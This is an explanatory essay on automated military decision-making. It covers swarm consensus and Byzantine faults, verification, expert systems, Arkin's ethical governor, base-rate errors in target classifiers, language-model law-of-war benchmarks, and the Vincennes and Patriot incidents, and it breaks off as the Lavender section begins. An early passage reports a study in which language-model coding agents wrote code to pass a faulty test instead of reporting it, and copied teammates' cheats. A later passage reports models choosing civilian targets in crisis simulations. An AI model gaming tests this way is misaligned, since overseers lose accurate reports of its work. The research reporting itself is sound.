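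Each robot could record its own observation before it hears from the others, and the swarm could report how many robots had looked for themselves. This takes more time and battery power because every robot has to go and look. It also prevents only mistakes that robots copy from each other, because robots with the same flawed software will still make the same mistake independently.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) documents another kind of spreading, among software agents built on language models. The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so a correct program would fail it. They were told to report any task they could not complete, and were forbidden to write code just to pass the test. Vaid measured how often they broke this rule in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

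Only 7 percent of the agents cheated when working alone, but 94 percent of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left them in the record, 34 percent of the agents who saw one still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. Cheating rose from 11 percent of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12 percent.

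This is strong evidence about some language-model agents in one kind of task, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The cheating did not persist in the large networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

These results are much weaker evidence about robots than about software agents. The software agents could read a teammate's code, learn a method from it and treat the word "accepted" as permission. A Kilobot applies a fixed formula to the labels it receives, such as "red", so it has no instructions to disobey or approval to interpret. The results would matter much more for a swarm that used language models to plan its work or discuss its targets. Vaid's advice to test agents in groups as well as individually seems sound for robots too, though for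 other reasons.

### Faulty robots and false messages

Ordinary voting rules don't account for some of the ways robots fail. A stuck sensor might make a robot keep reporting the same answer, or an enemy might take the robot over or alter its messages. In their comparison of copying and cross-inhibition, Zakir and colleagues found that the same mathematical terms can describe stubborn robots, altered messages and a tendency to discover one option more easily. A supervisor who sees only the vote totals may therefore be unable to tell a broken robot from an attack.

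A small share of false messages can change a swarm's decision. In one of their cases, the worse option was 92 percent as good as the better one, and one update in 20 came from outside the normal exchange of opinions. If about three-quarters of those outside updates favoured the worse option, which is less than 4 percent of all updates, the copying rule left the swarm evenly divided.

Computer scientists call a component "Byzantine" if it can behave in any way, including sending different messages to different recipients. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around a city, some of them traitors, trying to agree on a plan by messenger. The paper proves that with ordinary messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total.

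For example, suppose one of three rescue drones is the leader and must tell the two followers where to land. If the leader works correctly and sends "meadow", but the second follower is faulty and tells the first that the leader sent "car park", the first follower should still land in the meadow. If the leader is faulty instead, it might send "meadow" to the first follower and "car park" to the second, which relays that message accurately. The first follower has received the same messages as before, so it lands in the meadow again. By the same reasoning, the second lands in the car park, and the two working drones end up in different places.

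Adding a fourth drone solves the problem. Each of the three followers compares the message it received from the leader with the versions the other two relay, and takes the majority. In general, a swarm needs at least 3*m* + 1 drones to tolerate *m* faulty ones, so a swarm of 50 can tolerate 16.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove the two-thirds limit, because a follower can then prove what the leader said. The sound drones must still be able to reach one another through other sound drones. Signatures also make failed links less harmful. Without them, a failed link between two drones counts towards the number of faults the swarm can survive.

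Tolerating faulty drones takes time and radio traffic. To share one drone's report across a swarm of 50, the original method needs up to 49 × 48 = 2,352 messages if it has to tolerate one faulty drone, and up to 110,544 if it has to tolerate two. Lamport and colleagues noted that combining messages would reduce these numbers, but they expected them to stay high.

The guarantee ensures only that all the sound members use the same information, which may itself be wrong. If fifty drones all mistake an inflatable tank for a real one, they still count as sound because none has misreported what it detected, so there is no faulty member to outvote. The remedy for a decoy is a check that doesn't depend on the swarm's own sensors, such as a second look by a person or a different kind of aircraft. That check takes time and usually requires a working radio link.

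In their 1982 paper, Lamport and colleagues argued that a few traitors can swing a vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice is a bad one. That assumption fits landing sites better than targets. If a swarm is almost evenly divided over whether a vehicle is an ambulance or an ammunition truck, the close vote shows that the evidence is weak, and one of the two answers could be disastrous. Their rule that a general who receives no order retreats is useful in such cases. A swarm could likewise treat a close vote or a missing message as a "no", although anyone able to block messages could then stop it from acting.

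### Voting robots out

Another approach is to find the bad members and ignore them. The simplest version, outlier rejection, discards reports that differ too much from the rest. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, studied where it fails. Their robots had to estimate how much of a floor was white, and the correct answer was 25 percent. An earlier filter accepted only estimates within ten percentage points of the group's current average.

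The filter worked when faulty robots joined a healthy swarm one at a time, but it failed when half of the original robots always reported zero. The average fell so low that the filter treated the true figure of 25 percent as an outlier and rejected the honest robots that joined later. Robots whose reports stayed just inside the limit could also pull the average down gradually.

The researchers replaced the filter with a vote. About every eight minutes, each robot listed the members it suspected, and the swarm expelled any robot that appeared on at least half the lists. A blockchain, a shared record that no single robot can alter, counted the votes. New robots had to contribute a number of valid estimates before they could vote.

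This probation period mattered a great deal. In one set of simulations, 12 honest robots faced faulty newcomers, with two more arriving after every expulsion. When newcomers could vote after one valid estimate, they helped to expel the honest robots, and the faulty share of the swarm reached 100 percent. When they had to supply ten estimates first, the faulty share still rose as high as 80 percent, but it fell below a third once the researchers stopped adding faulty robots. Runs with real robots, starting with eight, followed a similar pattern, though there was only one run per setting.

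But the swarm also expelled honest robots. The white tiles lay in clusters, so an honest robot that had crossed mostly white floor could look faulty. This is a serious drawback for any swarm that searches for something rare. For example, the two drones that first saw the forest fire turn would be outliers, and a strict filter would discard their reports.

### A swarm in two halves

Lost links can lead parts of a swarm to make conflicting decisions. If a hill cuts 50 drones into groups of 30 and 20, each group may agree on a different landing site with no sign that anything is wrong. If the drones needed votes from 26 members, more than half of the original swarm, before acting, only the larger group could decide. But if the hill divides them 25 to 25, or 25 drones crash, no group can decide. A lower threshold would avoid this deadlock, but two separated groups could again make conflicting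 decisions.

### Behaviour that nobody specified

A swarm can also go wrong when every robot works as its designers intended, because the group's behaviour emerges from many interactions. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) makes the very general argument that a robot swarm modelled on nature inherits the risks of natural swarms along with their useful properties. *AI, Robots, and Swarms* (Ilachinski, 2017), a study for the research organisation CNA, makes a similarly general argument, calling unanticipated behaviour "a virtual certainty" in sufficiently complex systems.

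Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, give the example of five robots that had to find three carriers in a public cloakroom and take them to a collection area, moving at random and steering around obstacles. The robots were supposed to stay away from the fire exit, but they kept wandering in front of it because they had no rule that kept them away. In simulation, the robots spent more time avoiding obstacles and one another than doing their work. The researchers feared that this could leave them moving constantly while getting nothing done.

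One suggestion was to put a radio beacon by the fire exit and program the robots to avoid it. This should work well, but only for hazards that somebody has thought of. Centralized control reduces surprises more broadly, but it makes the swarm depend on one machine.

### Why nobody can test everything

Each cloakroom robot is always in one of six states: searching, picking up, dropping off, or avoiding an obstacle during one of those three. Five robots therefore have 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations of states, which a computer can check easily. Fifty robots have about 8 × 10³⁸, and a computer checking a billion of these every second would need far longer than the age of the universe. Even that count leaves out the robots' positions, the weather and an opponent's actions. Ilachinski lists the number of possible states as one of the main reasons testers cannot certify autonomous systems by trying every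 possibility. A 2012 US directive had required tests to include analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, and Ilachinski wrote that existing testing practice made no allowance for it. Systems that learn also need repeated testing, since old results may no longer apply.

Formal verification can partly solve this problem. In model checking, software searches every state of a simplified mathematical model for one that breaks a rule. Abeywickrama and colleagues simplified their model by counting how many robots were in each state and ignoring which ones. For 50 robots, this would reduce the 8 × 10³⁸ combinations to about 3.5 million. They note that some earlier formal work, which did not use this shortcut, covered only two or three robots.

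A proof about a model applies to real robots only as far as the model describes them accurately. The cloakroom model took its probabilities from simulations, so the researchers compared it with a more realistic simulator and with five trials of real robots. The problem with the fire exit appeared in all of them, which makes the finding convincing, but its size varied. In trials of 200 seconds, a robot stood in the forbidden zone for an average of 46 seconds in the realistic simulation and 73 seconds in the real arena. More than one robot was in the surrounding buffer zone for 11 seconds in the simulation and 44 seconds in reality. With so few trials, some of the gap may be due to chance, but anyone who relied on the simulator alone would probably have underestimated the danger.

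The methods therefore suit different questions. *AERoS* (2023), a proposed process for checking the safety of swarms, recommends simulation or physical tests for studying a faulty motor, because the physics of a damaged wheel are hard to write down. It recommends formal analysis for questions such as how long robots are likely to stay stuck in one state.

Robots can also check themselves during a mission. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) describes an outdoor test of this with eight drones. About twice a second, each drone calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast the box to the others. If two boxes overlapped, the drones braked. The researchers then ordered all eight to fly to the same point, and none collided.

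Even so, each drone received only about 60 percent of the messages it should have. Phillips and colleagues call that loss rate dangerously high for a safety system. They calculate that the onboard computers could have handled almost 4,000 drones, but the radios would fail with far fewer. Such problems are easy to miss indoors, where most researchers work. They surveyed 330 recent papers on swarms and multi-robot systems and found that 8 percent included any outdoor experiment and only 1 percent tested more than three drones outdoors.

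Collision avoidance is also unusually easy to verify, because the rule "these two boxes must not overlap" is exact and a drone can check it from positions and speeds. But a computer can check a rule such as "do not attack civilian vehicles" only if someone first defines a civilian vehicle in terms of what the drone's sensors can measure.

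## What expert systems can and cannot settle about a target

Since the 1970s, programmers have tried to write down human judgement as rules that a computer can follow. The resulting expert systems can apply a definition of a civilian vehicle correctly every time and still be wrong about a particular vehicle, because they depend on a person or another system for the facts about it.

### Facts, rules and explanations

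In an expert system, a program called the inference engine compares if-then rules with the facts of the case. When the facts meet all of a rule's conditions, the rule "fires" and adds its conclusion to the facts, which may cause another rule to fire. The system can then list the rules that fired to explain its answer.

Suppose a radar crew near a border is tracking an aircraft that is too far away to see, and its expert system has four rules:

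1. If an aircraft sends a civilian identification code and matches a filed flight plan, it is a probable airliner.
2. If an aircraft is not known to be a probable airliner, is outside the civilian air corridors and has not answered the radio, it is suspicious.
3. If an aircraft is a probable airliner, keep watching it.
4. If an aircraft is suspicious, alert the duty officer.

The aircraft is an airliner that has left its corridor to avoid a storm, and its pilots are listening to the wrong radio frequency. The table shows what the system concludes about it and what happens when the radar software attaches the airliner's code to a nearby military aircraft.

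| Aircraft | Facts the system receives | Rules that fire | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | All of them, correctly | 1, then 3 | Probable airliner |
| Airliner | All except the flight plan | 2, then 4 | Suspicious |
| Military aircraft | The airliner's code, and so its flight plan | 1, then 3 | Probable airliner |

In the second case, the system labels the airliner suspicious because its flight plan arrived late. This happens partly because the rule's wording, "not known to be", treats a missing fact as false. The programmers could instead require positive evidence that the aircraft is not an airliner. Then no rule would apply and the officer would get no answer, which is safer only if the crew holds its fire until it has one.

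An inference engine can also work backwards from a question. To find out whether the aircraft is an airliner, it would look for a code and a flight plan, find no plan, and prompt the officer to call air traffic control. This helps when a fact is missing, but not in the third case, where the engine has every fact it needs and one is wrong. The explanation would correctly list the code and flight plan as the basis for the conclusion, but it wouldn't show that the code belonged to another aircraft.

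### Classifiers and language models

An image classifier contains no rules of this kind. Its developers give it thousands of labelled pictures, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its labels mostly match theirs. For a new picture, it returns a label and a score, such as "truck, 0.93". It can often recognise a truck from an angle that nobody thought to describe. But it has no written definition of a truck to correct, so developers usually have to fix mistakes by collecting more pictures and retraining it. The score is easy to misread, because 0.93 does not necessarily mean a 93 percent chance that the object is a truck.

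A language model, which learns from large amounts of text, can read rules of engagement (a force's orders about when it may use weapons) in ordinary English and apply them to a situation their writers did not foresee. An expert system would need a programmer to translate those orders first. However, a language model may change its answer when someone rewords the question, whereas an expert system with fixed rules always gives the same answer from the same facts.

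The Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2016 report for US lawmakers, calls these two approaches "top down" and "bottom up". It suggests that strict legal limits, or a switch for aborting an attack, may be easier to build into a weapon whose designers programmed its rules than into one that learned its behaviour. In practice, designers can combine the two. Learned recognition software identifies an object, for example as an armoured vehicle, and programmed rules limit what the weapon may do next. The rules might make it ignore anything it detects outside a certain area or after a certain time. The Swedish test drone that picked out an engineering vehicle worked roughly like this, using recognition software and a map that people had drawn.

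Older weapons have a similar structure. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes how US autonomous weapons compare what they detect with a library of approved targets and do not attack anything that doesn't match. People also limit where and for how long the weapons search. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, presents these limits as evidence of caution, and they do make a weapon more predictable. But rules that rely on a label cannot check whether it is correct. If the software labels a civilian pickup as a military truck, every later rule can work correctly and still let the attack proceed.

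### From Strategic Computing to air defence

By the early 1980s, expert systems were among the most successful kinds of AI, and the US military wanted them for vehicles, cockpits and command posts. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) set out a programme that would cost about $600 million in its first five years.

The plan illustrated the need with a radar that was supposed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. In a recent conflict, the other side, which owned the same radar, sent in groups of four aircraft that split up in different directions as they came over the horizon. The radar kept jittering around the middle of the group until it lost track of all four. The solution was logically simple, but the troops couldn't put it into the computer themselves, so engineers at home had to write it, test it and send it out, which took several days. DARPA hoped expert systems would let people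 change the rules quickly and read the reasons for a conclusion. That would have shortened the delay, but people would still have noticed the tactic only after the radar had lost track of some aircraft.

Expert systems at the time had about 2,000 rules on average. DARPA estimated that a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle would need about 6,500, and that software to help a naval commander run a battle would need about 20,000.

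The results were mixed, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. The Navy's system was the clearest success. Developers installed it at Pearl Harbor, fed it the same data the fleet's headquarters received, and improved it as officers tried it out. By 1987 it could cut the time for some tasks from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes.

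The Pilot's Associate, which combined five expert systems to advise a combat pilot, never entered service. In a 1988 simulation it dealt with a stuck fuel valve and drew up a new mission plan, but it needed 180 minutes of computing for 30 minutes of flight. Its component systems also worked toward separate goals and sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. In 1991 two Air Force officers on the project listed reasoning under uncertainty and methods of verifying rule-based systems among the technologies still missing. Computers have since become fast enough, but those two problems have been much harder to solve. They mattered less to the planners at Pearl Harbor, who had time to question an answer before acting on it.

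Air defence systems have used simpler rules for longer. Researchers trace them to SAGE, a computer network that the United States introduced in the late 1950s. SAGE turned radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences could reach each aircraft, and the operators then gave the orders. In the 1980s, the Army's Patriot missiles and the Navy's Aegis ships gained automatic modes for raids too large for people to handle. These systems therefore developed alongside Strategic Computing rather than out of it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Patriot and Aegis among the weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves "under defined conditions".

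Operators can set some of those conditions. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for ships' technical manuals, refers to "doctrine" that people enter into a combat system by hand to adjust and select its automatic reactions. The crew makes a judgement in advance, and the computer applies it when a threat appears. *Rules of engagement policies automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, a thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School, argues that the computer should check all the rules of engagement itself, because missile defence is too fast for people to do more than override it.

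Rules suit missile defense unusually well. The Congressional Research Service describes defensive weapons as shooting down objects that meet "strictly defined criteria", and a radar can measure criteria such as speed and direction. Few civilian objects behave like an incoming missile, although Aegis and Patriot crews have made fatal mistakes about aircraft. But a rule that is right in one situation can be wrong in the next, and an expert system will keep applying it until someone updates the system. DARPA noted in 1983 that commanders were particularly worried about the transition from peace to war, when rules of engagement may change quickly.

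### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed using rules to restrain a robot that could otherwise decide to fire. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) built a prototype with US Army funding and called it an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), researchers generally consider the governor the first working example of a machine that reasons explicitly about ethics.

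The governor doesn't look for targets. Another part of the robot proposes an attack, and the governor then checks the proposal as follows:

1. **Authority.** Someone must have authorised the robot to use lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and the attack must have a military purpose.
2. **Evidence.** The governor turns sensor data, maps and orders into statements such as "the target is near a hospital". If the robot is not certain enough about what the target is, by a standard that people set before the mission, it may not attack.
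3. **Prohibitions.** These come from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If even one applies, the governor suppresses the attack.
4. **Obligations.** These come from the rules of engagement, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If none applies, the governor also suppresses the attack, since the absence of a prohibition does not amount to permission.
5. **Civilian harm.** The governor looks for the way of attacking that would do the least damage. If even that would do too much for a target of that importance, it suppresses the attack.

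When the governor suppresses an attack, it reports which constraint was responsible so that a person or the robot's planning software can choose another action. Changing the prohibitions that represent the law of war requires "two-key" permission.

In the published design, a prohibition blocks an attack only if the governor has evidence that the prohibition's conditions hold. If the map omits a hospital, the rule that protects hospitals presumably has no effect. A missing order, by contrast, prevents an attack, because the robot cannot fire without an obligation.

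Arkin and colleagues tested the prototype in MissionLab, a robot simulator. They set a simulated drone to attack every enemy it identified, so the governor was its main restraint. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside the permitted area. The governor suppressed the attack because it treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark. This rule did not depend on the funeral and would not have applied if the soldiers had been burying someone in an ordinary field.

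In the other scenario, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and an occupied taxi. The drone was under orders to engage convoys, and no rule prohibited attacking this one. The governor rejected options that would have damaged either building and found one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack because its settings permitted limited civilian harm for a target of that importance.

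These scenarios are reasonable evidence that the logic works when the facts are right. But the simulated drone had already confidently identified the soldiers and the convoy, so the scenarios provide almost no evidence about whether a real drone could get the facts right.

Operators can also override the governor's constraints. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) designed a companion program, the "responsibility advisor", partly to deal with such overrides. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that an override would send a message to military lawyers for later review, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks. It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever planned to use either program, and Arkin said he got "little or no feedback". Arkin and a colleague later adapted the governor for healthcare, where it monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers.

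### How would the robot know?

*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) criticizes the governor's design because it only filters attacks that other software has proposed, and because it cannot learn, so people have to make every adjustment. In a safeguard, the inability to learn seems more like an advantage, because people can read the prohibitions before a mission and know that they will not change during it.

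*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) constructs variations on the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several) in which a machine provably cannot meet the moral standards its makers claim. The governor avoids simple contradictions by putting prohibitions ahead of obligations, so the robot can always comply by not firing. But this can defeat a rule's purpose. If someone drives a truck full of explosives towards a museum, a rule against attacking anything near a museum would stop the robot from protecting the museum.

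Establishing the facts is a more serious difficulty. Under the governor's procedure, the robot should reclassify enemies who have surrendered or been wounded as non-combatants and ask friendly forces to take them prisoner. The rule is sound, but a surrender triggers it only if the robot recognises the surrender, and the paper does not explain how it would do so. Neither scenario includes a surrender. A soldier who raises both arms may be surrendering or waving to a friend, and one who lies still may be wounded or taking aim.

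Arkin and colleagues called accurate identification of targets "a major assumption of this research" and said they believed it would ultimately be possible. If the robot's certainty is too low, it is not allowed to attack, though it can try to get a better look. Class slides from Tufts University quote Arkin as not believing that an uncrewed system can be "perfectly ethical in the battlefield". In a later paper, *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues describe the aim as reducing harm to civilians. Arkin writes in a chapter for the United Nations that a person still gives the robot its mission, as a commander does for a soldier.

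Comparing robots with soldiers is fair, since soldiers also misread surrenders, and a robot will not shoot out of anger or shock. But the governor can't ensure that a robot does better than a soldier. It removes errors that come from ignoring a rule, such as shooting someone despite seeing their white flag, but errors that come from misreading a person, such as missing the flag, depend on the sensors and the recognition software.

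### Why a 95 percent accurate classifier can be mostly wrong

A classifier's accuracy is by itself a poor guide to how far to trust its alerts, so demanding a high level of certainty may not be enough. Suppose a district contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are rocket launchers. A classifier checks them all, and it is 95 percent accurate both on launchers and on everything else.

If a classifier that is 95 percent accurate for both launchers and other vehicles checked 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them launchers, it would correctly flag 19 of the launchers. It would also wrongly flag 5 percent of the other 980 vehicles, which is 49. Only 19 of its 68 alerts, or 28 percent, would be right. Someone who knows only that the classifier is 95 percent accurate might expect three or four of those alerts to be wrong.

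The result depends on the base rate, meaning the share of the objects that really are of the sought kind:

| Launchers per 1,000 vehicles | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 2 | About 50 | 4% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |

The same classifier could therefore do well on a test range where half the vehicles are targets and badly in a town where almost none are. A governor that treated "95 percent" as the probability that each flagged vehicle was a launcher would send all 68 on to the next check. It could correct for the base rate only if someone could estimate, before the search, how many launchers were in the district.

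Rules can help by removing some of the other vehicles from consideration. If the permitted area excludes 700 of them and none of the launchers, the classifier will produce 14 false alerts instead of 49, and 58 percent of its alerts will be right. A second, equally accurate check would help more. Even without the rules, it would raise the share of correct alerts from 28 to 88 percent, as long as its errors were independent of the first one's. With neither the rules nor a second check, the classifier would have to be right about approximately 99.8 percent of the other vehicles for nine in ten alerts to be correct.

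By the same arithmetic, a larger search area can be more dangerous, because it may add thousands of ordinary vehicles and hardly any launchers. The Pentagon successfully tested a munition called LOCAAS that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and other targets in its library. According to Work, it never entered service because defence leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search grew larger or longer. CAPTOR, a US deep-water mine that attacked submarines, was a much easier case because it listened only for submarines and ignored surface ships, and Work notes that there were no civilian objects deep under the sea for it to hit.

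### Which legal questions fit into rules

The rules that work best use facts a machine can measure or look up. A no-strike list, for example, names places a force may not attack, such as hospitals and water plants.

| Question | What a rule would need | How well a rule can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target on a no-strike list? | Its position and a current list | Well |
| Is it inside the permitted area? | Its position and a boundary | Well |
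| Is the attack within the permitted time? | A clock | Very well |
| Is this person a civilian? | The person's role, which may not be visible | Badly |
| Is a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting? | What the person is doing at that moment, and its connection to the fighting | Badly |
| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | Forecasts of the harm and the military gain, and a way to compare them | Badly |

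Even the first three questions depend on people keeping the facts up to date. A no-strike list won't protect a clinic that moved into a school last week unless someone adds the school. But this kind of error is at least easy to define, find and correct.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) distinguishes rules that specify what a machine may do in a given context from constraints that specify what must not happen. Constraints are easier to write safely, because a crude one can err on the side of restraint. A ban on attacking anything within 500 metres of a hospital goes further than the law requires, but its main drawback is that it prevents some lawful attacks. A crude permission, such as "any truck on this road is military", could lead the machine to attack a civilian driver.

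Civilian status is hard to determine because it depends on facts that may not be reliably visible. Some fighters wear no uniform, and some civilians carry guns to protect their homes. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. That rule is easy to program, but the programmer would have to decide how much doubt triggers it, and the machine would need a reliable way to measure that doubt.

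Civilians lose their protection from attack only for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. A civilian who drives shells to a gun crew during a battle is probably taking a direct part, but one who drives the same shells from a factory to a distant warehouse probably isn't, although the shells are a lawful target. The truck may look the same on camera in both cases. A rule could include distance to the front, but it would need exceptions for drivers who are lost, fleeing or acting under threat.

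Proportionality is harder still, because it compares two different things, military necessity and civilian harm. People rated each target's "military necessity" from 1 to 5, and the governor used a table that specified how much civilian harm each level permitted, from none at level 1 to "high" at level 5. Arkin and colleagues called the values purely hypothetical. The convoy in their second scenario had a necessity of 2, which allowed low civilian harm. If someone had entered a 1 instead, the table would have forbidden an attack that put the taxi's occupants at risk.

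People judge whether the harm is excessive when they choose the numbers in the table, before they know about the taxi, and the computer only looks up the result. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* concludes that no known ethical governor could do the reasoning needed to tell whether a response is proportional. That still seems right about rule-based governors. Setting a ceiling on civilian harm in advance may be a useful extra limit, but an attack can stay below the ceiling and still be excessive if the military gain turns out to be trivial.

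### Language models and their explanations

Language models can consider details that no rule mentions, which might make them better suited to such judgements. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios and scored how well their answers complied with the law of armed conflict. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 92 percent. A large open model, Qwen3.5, scored 79 percent, and Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on portable equipment, scored 31 percent. A model's refusal rate for military requests did not predict how lawful its answers were when it did respond.

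Disproportionate force was the language models' most common violation, at 38 percent of the total. Attacks on protected sites made up 27 percent and the use of restricted weapons 11 percent. Simple lists of protected sites and restricted weapons could probably catch many of the violations in these last two groups, which suggests that rules could usefully check a language model's proposals, though they would help much less with judging proportionality.

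*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 on decisions over several turns in 90 simulated crises. All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so these rates are probably out of date for the best ones. The small model's low score in *WARBENCH* is more relevant to drones, which have limited room for computers and may have no link to a larger model elsewhere. A written scenario also gives the model many of the facts a drone would have to establish for itself.

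Language models can explain their answers more fluently than expert systems, but less dependably. An expert system's list of rules records the steps that produced the answer, whereas a language model's explanation is more generated text, with no guarantee that the reasons in it determined the answer. If the explanation for rejecting an attack is that a school is nearby, a tester can remove the school from the scenario and run the model again. If the model still rejects the attack, the school was not the only deciding reason, and may not have been one at all. Such tests can expose a bad explanation, but a commander with seconds to decide cannot run them. The explanation may still be useful as an argument that a person can check against the evidence.

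Systems that combine rules with learning produce explanations of mixed quality. *Reinforcement learning applications to combat identification* (Mooren, 2017) explored identifying aircraft with Soar, a rule-based program that can learn from rewards which of its options to prefer. Such a program can report which rule it used, but its preference for that rule may come from thousands of earlier trials. When a classifier supplies the facts, the record might read "inside the permitted area, not on the no-strike list, military truck, 0.93". A reviewer can verify the first two entries with a map and a list, but needs the picture to verify the third, and preferably another source of information about the truck.

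## What happens when people approve a machine's targets

A reviewer who sees only the label "military truck, 0.93" can approve an attack while deciding very little. An approval is a formality, whoever signs the order, unless that person would have refused a bad recommendation. Refusing one takes some way of noticing that it is bad, enough time to look, and the authority to say no. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

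The table compares four cases in which people acted on a computer's account of a target.

| Case | What the software reported | What people could check | Time they had | What inquiries found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft at an airliner's speed | The readings on their own screens | Under four minutes | The crew misread correct data |
| Patriot batteries, 2003 | Two friendly jets were enemy missiles | Little beyond the Patriot's own display | About a minute in one case | The software was wrong, and crews had learned to trust it |
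| Lavender, Gaza war | A man was probably a militant | Intelligence files, if they opened them | Reportedly about 20 seconds | No public inquiry, and the army disputes the account |
| Minab school, 2026 | The site was a military facility | Satellite images and public sources | Unclear | The record was years out of date, and nobody corrected it |

### The Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the Vincennes fired two missiles at the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

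The ship's Aegis system had tracked the airliner correctly. The airliner was climbing inside a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. Crew members also reported a military identification code associated with Iranian F-14s. But the airliner was continuously sending a civilian code, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* reports that the crew of at least one other American ship read the same information correctly.

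The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He had real power to refuse, but he based his approval on what other people told him the screens showed. The displays also made it hard to tell whether the plane was climbing, because an operator had to compare successive altitude readings on a small screen and work out the trend mentally.

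Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the plane had *not* come to join the fight (the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). Missing evidence counted against the people on board, which is also the problem with a rule that treats an aircraft as suspicious when it is "not known to be" an airliner.

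Crowe's first public account had repeated several of the crew's mistakes, including the claim that the plane was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The official inquiry blamed stress for much of what went wrong, and the Pentagon cleared the captain and crew. A memorandum in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) directed that the one administrative censure be withdrawn.

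The Vincennes is a rather poor example of the dangers of automated weapons, though people often cite it as one, because the crew would have done better to rely on the computer.

### The Patriot batteries

US Patriot crews made the opposite mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 23, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as the Patriot's own. On April 2, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

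In 2004, a British board of inquiry into the Tornado incident reported that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They could check little in that time. The jet's identification signal had probably failed, and the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace because the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States. If they had waited, the jet would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it. But the crew believed that a missile was coming at them, so waiting would have made little sense to them.

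The board also criticised the classification rules, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than just those Iraq might have had. Broader rules match more missiles but also more friendly jets.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had been trained to trust the software. This approach made sense for the heavy missile attacks the designers expected. In Iraq, however, there were few enemy missiles and tens of thousands of coalition flights. With so many friendly aircraft passing Patriot radars, even a very rare error was likely to kill somebody.

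The crews were formally in charge, but they had neither the information nor the training to disagree with the software. Horowitz (2016) notes in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that no one was held personally accountable for the system's malfunction in 2003.

### Lavender

Missile crews have only seconds to decide because missiles are fast. The haste in Israel's reported use of a program called Lavender is more troubling because the targets did not require it.

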